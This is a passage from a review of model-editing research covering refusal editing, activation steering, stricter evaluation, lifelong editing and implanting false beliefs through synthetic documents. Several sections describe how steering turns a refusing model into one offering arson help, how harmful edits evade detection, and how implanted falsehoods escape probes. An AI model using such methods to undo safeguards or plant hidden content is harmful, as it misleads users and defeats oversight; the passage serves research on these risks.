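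Evidence on side effects is mixed. On Qwen, Hwang and colleagues found little loss of quality except for the trait "perceiving". They report the same result on Mistral-7B, but the published quality scores for the two models are identical in every cell, so one set is probably a copying error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues, in *DPN-LE* (2026), found that existing neuron-editing methods change personality but substantially reduce general performance. They trace the loss to neurons that serve both personality and general knowledge.

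### Refusal as a disposition

The ZJUNLP group has had more success editing models to refuse harmful requests, as Mengru Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Xiaohan Wang is not an author of this paper, though Mengru Wang also co-wrote the personality paper.

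The DINM method needs one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe response. It finds the layer where the hidden states for the two responses differ most and tunes one MLP matrix in that layer to make the safe response more likely. A second term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's answer to an ordinary question. The edit generalized well to other questions and attacks. The average share of safe responses rose from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral-7B and from 43.51% to 86.74% on LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

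Besides editing the model, DINM adds a short instruction to the end of every request, and that instruction alone produced about half of the overall gain on both models. Refusal is also an easier target than neuroticism because it almost has a single correct wording. GPT-4 was told to begin the safe responses with "I am sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request", which suits every harmful question. Refusals can also spread to harmless questions. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologized and declined to answer. DINM also tended to produce repetitive text.

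Mengru Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the source of toxic output, while ordinary safety training only bypasses it. They measured a 2.72% reduction in the toxicity of the edited weights and call the mechanism hypothetical.

### From editing to steering

*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the group's next toolkit, steers a model, which means adjusting its behavior while it runs, without changing its weights. Xiaohan Wang is again not among the authors. In one of the toolkit's main methods, the user supplies pairs of examples with and without the wanted quality. The software computes the difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds and adds a multiple of that difference whenever the model writes. This suits a disposition better than a fixed edit does, because the user can vary the strength or switch it off.

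On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this method raised the share of positive responses from 59.38% to 72.76%, compared with 66.96% for an automatically written prompt. Ziwen Xu and colleagues warn that stronger steering doesn't consistently give better results. They measured only safety and sentiment, and their only illustration of personality is one example in which the steered model says it is alive. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) applies steering directly to the Big Five traits and reports that it can strengthen a trait while performance on standard benchmarks stays high.

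The same controls can also make a model less safe. In the toolkit's safety example, a model that had refused to explain how to commit arson offers to help once steered. Weight edits and edits in the prompt can also implant harmful content. Qinghua Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *EditRisk-Bench* that such edits are hard to detect because they leave a model's general abilities largely intact.

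## How edits fare under stricter tests and against fine-tuning and retrieval

The usual tests of editing give the model help that it would not get from a user. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods without that help. The methods corrected 38.5% of a model's mistakes on average, compared with roughly 96% in the usual tests.

Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?", from three standard question-answering collections. They edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly, with the right answer as the target. QAEdit therefore tests correction, unlike CounterFact and ConceptEdit. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, FT-M corrected 61.1% of the mistakes, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2% and MEND 33.3%. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights, corrected 21.6%, and GRACE 1.2%.

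The choice of questions explains little of the drop. On the older ZsRE dataset, average reliability across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the test procedure changed.

### What the usual tests hide

Most editing papers test a model with teacher forcing, which means feeding it the correct earlier words of the answer. If the target is "Horacio Coppola", the tester supplies "Horacio" and checks whether the model predicts "Coppola" next, even if the model would have started with another name. The usual tests also cut the output to the length of the target, so anything the model would write after "Coppola" doesn't count.

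Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. The first two columns below show the percentage of matching tokens, and the other three show the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct.

| Method | Teacher forcing | Own words, cut to length | Same, judged | Natural stop | Natural stop, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 52.8 |
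| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing made little difference to most methods, probably because the answers are short. Cutting outputs to the length of the correct answer hid far more errors. When an edited model had to stop by itself, it might repeat "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, or, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, answer "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of the drop in scores therefore occurs because the model stored the answer but didn't stop after giving it. Adding task instructions to the prompt helped most methods to stop, but it made GRACE's edits fail because they depend on the question looking much as it did during the edit.

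Wang's reliability score also uses teacher forcing, and ConceptEdit's definitions are long enough for errors to build up. A model that predicts each token correctly 98% of the time when given the correct earlier tokens would write a whole 13-token definition correctly only about 77% of the time, if its errors were independent. Concept Consistency, which scores definitions the model writes freely, already showed part of this gap in 2024.

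The stricter procedure is now called WILD. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) ran it with EasyEdit, the ZJUNLP toolkit, so the toolkit's users no longer have to rely on the older scores.

### A thousand edits in a row

A model in use has to keep its edits, unlike the models in ConceptEdit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in a row, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% on all three models, from between 55% and 69% for single edits. Its locality, which measures how well unrelated answers are preserved, was at most 2.8%. GRACE again preserved unrelated answers perfectly but got only about 2% of its edits right.

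FT-M did best, averaging 40.5%. The paper gives 9.3% as the average for the other methods, but its published scores produce that figure only if FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is below 3%.

Later edits overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues split 100 edits into five batches and applied them with MEMIT, success on the first batch fell sharply as they applied the rest. MEMIT did best when it received all its edits at once, as its design would suggest. But no method exceeded 30% success on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B at any batch size.

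### Adding "not" to the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether an edited model's answer depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, they changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" is now a wrong answer. They tested nine methods, all MEMIT or relatives of it, with 2,000 edits per dataset.

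On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the MultiCounterFact dataset, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 98.2% of the time after "is" and 69.4% of the time after "is not". With AlphaEdit, the rates were 95.6% and 73.1%. Such errors are likely because these methods change the model's internal state at the end of "Darrieux". The model reads from left to right, so that state and the change to it are the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. Only later processing can tell the two prompts apart.

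Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods "collapse entirely" on all four datasets, which is too strong. On WikiCounterFact, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 77.5% of the time after "is" and only 6.2% after "is not". A looser score counts how often the new answer ("English", for example) is more probable than the old one ("French"), and after "is not" that was still 80.3% of the time.

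They also give no results for unedited models on negated prompts. If the original model completes "is not" with "French" about as often as the edited model completes it with "English", the weakness with negation existed before the edit.

Their second test does take the original model into account. The edited model is asked whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true, and the test excludes statements that the model called true both before and after the edit. MEMIT's accuracy on MultiCounterFact was 64.6% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 37.3% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the models gave the new answer directly in 98.2% and 93.4% of cases. The gap resembles the one in ConceptEdit between reciting a definition and applying it. But the desired answer is always "true", so an edit that made the model answer "true" more often would raise the score. That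 may be why a method called EMMET scored 74.1% on one dataset, even though the edited model gave the new answer directly only 38.2% of the time.

### Looking facts up instead

Retrieval avoids accumulated damage because it does not change the weights. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, compared retrieval with editing on WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers. They built the set from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and applied it in eight rounds to five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

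Their retrieval system stores each question with its answer. For each new question, it finds the two most similar stored questions and adds them, with their answers, to the prompt. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on the updates themselves, roughly three times that of the editing methods. Such accuracy is close to guaranteed, because the memory holds the exact question and its answer. The more informative scores are 78.64% on rephrased questions and 66.16% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate. Accuracy on older updates fell as the memory filled, and answering took up to twice as long.

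Retrieval also has trouble with the ripple effects of an edit. It hardly helped with questions that combine two updates. For example, one fact might be that the podcast is named after the iPod, and the other that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the product that the podcast is named after?" doesn't mention the iPod, so the second fact is hard to find. The system retrieved both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models struggled to combine them.

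ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but its accuracy fell to that of the unedited model within 10,000 updates. Ordinary fine-tuning did better without adding computation per answer. Thede and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined. Averaging the new weights into the old ones after each round, with a coefficient of 0.25, slowed learning at first but kept accuracy stable to the end.

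*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) refines the retrieval approach. Its method, LightEdit, uses a trained classifier to discard retrieved facts that don't bear on the question. If any facts remain, LightEdit adds them to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If none remain, the unedited model answers, which protects locality. On ZsRE, LightEdit scored 95.43% on reliability, 94.83% on generalization and 99.66% on locality, compared with 91.43%, 57.25% and 37.93% for AlphaEdit.

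These figures are probably not comparable with results under WILD. In the LightEdit tests, the unedited model scores 28.45% on reliability for ZsRE, while Ikram and colleagues measured 2% to 3% for an unedited Llama-3 model under WILD. The LightEdit scoring seems more lenient, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap between the methods.

### Fine-tuning with the usual training loop

Wanli Yang, first author of the QAEdit study, also led a reassessment of fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier comparisons set up fine-tuning badly. Editing researchers had trained the model on one fact until it memorized it, then moved on to the next, an approach Yang and colleagues call depth-first. Normal training is breadth-first, with repeated passes through the whole dataset.

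With 1,000 ZsRE edits, changing only the training order of FT-M, from depth-first to breadth-first, raised its reliability from 75.3% to 99.7% on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. FT-L, the variant that EasyEdit's 2023 paper used to argue that editing beats fine-tuning, had near-zero reliability in either order. It trains only on the last token of the answer, so its failure is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

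Yang and colleagues then averaged each update over several facts, which did less damage to the model's general abilities. They also searched for the best part of the model to train. Almost any layer could learn the edits, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing does not show where to edit. Training a single MLP matrix in a later layer usually preserved general abilities best. They call the resulting method LocFT-BF.

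Under WILD, with 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, LocFT-BF reached 98.97% reliability and 75.83% generalization and took about 0.3 seconds per edit. AlphaEdit reached 64.50% and 40.57% and took about 12 seconds per edit. On Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit's reliability was only about 3%, so its protection of existing knowledge did not carry over to those models.

LocFT-BF also scaled further than any earlier method its developers knew of. After 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reliability was 99.80%, and the average score on general tests had fallen only from 64.84% to 62.54%. Generalization was 57.60%, meaning the edited model still failed on more than two in five rephrased questions.

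The comparison favors LocFT-BF in one respect, because it trains on every fact many times, while the methods designed for successive edits handle each fact or batch once. If new facts arrive one by one, breadth-first training requires either keeping all the old facts and retraining on the whole collection, or waiting until there are enough new ones for a batch. Yang and colleagues consider this practical because the training is quick.

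### Editing that protects general abilities

CrispEdit, the method that Ikram and colleagues propose, is the best recent case for changing weights. It also uses gradient descent, but it restricts the direction of each step. Let θ₀ be the weights before the edit, θ the weights after it, and L the model's loss on ordinary text. If training has brought L to a minimum, then for small changes

L(θ) − L(θ₀) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀)

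where H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.00005. CrispEdit removes the steep directions from each training step and makes the edit in the flat ones. For real models it uses an approximation of H that doesn't require training to have reached a minimum.

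CrispEdit is less strict than AlphaEdit because it lets a layer's outputs for preserved knowledge change as long as the loss barely changes. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, the exact form of CrispEdit's constraint allows every change that AlphaEdit's allows. The extra freedom should leave more room for the edit itself.

They made 3,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and tested them under WILD, with and without a question-answering instruction in the prompt. MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) measure general ability. Scores are percentages.

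| Method | Reliability, with instruction | Reliability, without | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 22 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |

CrispEdit had the most successful edits, with almost no loss of ability. But its lead depends on including the instruction in the prompt. Without it, AlphaEdit scored 50.5% to CrispEdit's 38.4% on CounterFact, and 73.9% to 28.4% on questions from WikiBigEdit. An edit that works only with certain prompts is a poor correction for a model that the public uses.

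The two fine-tuning papers also report different results for LocFT-BF. It scored 98.97% in Yang and colleagues' paper, which introduced it, and 69.5% in Ikram and colleagues' paper, although both tests used WILD, the same model and 3,000 ZsRE edits. Ikram and colleagues report that it gets much worse at 10,000 edits, while Yang and colleagues found almost no loss of reliability at 100,000. Differences in settings may explain this, but neither team establishes whether they do, and each found its own method to be the best. Both teams report that MEMIT fails at this scale and that gradient descent can add thousands of facts without ruining the model.

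### Whether a new fact holds up when challenged

Reliability and paraphrase tests don't show whether a model uses a new fact in other tasks or sticks to it when a user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Believe It or Not*. They define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

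They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- Prompting used the most convincing of 20 system prompts written by Claude.
- AlphaEdit received the fact and its background as a series of single-sentence edits.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on 40,000 generated texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring the fact up everywhere.

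One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model used the false fact in such tasks after prompting or document fine-tuning, but mostly did not after AlphaEdit. They then told the model that some of its training had been false, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often stopped asserting the fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept asserting it unless it contradicted basic knowledge.

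AlphaEdit may be at a disadvantage in this test, since its designers built it for short statements about a named subject, not for facts with several paragraphs of background. The test is still fair for anyone who wants a correction to change the model's related answers too. Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents was a main reason for the wide effect of fine-tuning, and a single-sentence edit lacks that variety. Their method requires tens of thousands of generated documents for each fact. A true correction might need fewer, because it would agree with what else the model has learned, but Slocum and colleagues tested only falsehoods.

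They also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by document fine-tuning, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Falsehoods about these later events are also the most similar to an ordinary update, since nothing in the original training contradicts them.

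Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, avoided a separate training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. The model then tended to act on new facts placed there. On simple questions about these new facts, the original model acted on them without mentioning the prompt in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

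This weakens the case against prompting, because a model can learn to treat facts in its prompt more like its own knowledge. The original model's 9% also understates how well prompting works for corrections. In a smaller test, the untrained model followed the supplied fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without naming the prompt as the source. Sutradhar and Roger count naming the source as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge, but it would do no harm to a user who wants an up-to-date answer. When a user pushed back, the trained model held to the supplied facts better than a model with ordinary prompting, but less well than one fine-tuned on documents about that one fact.
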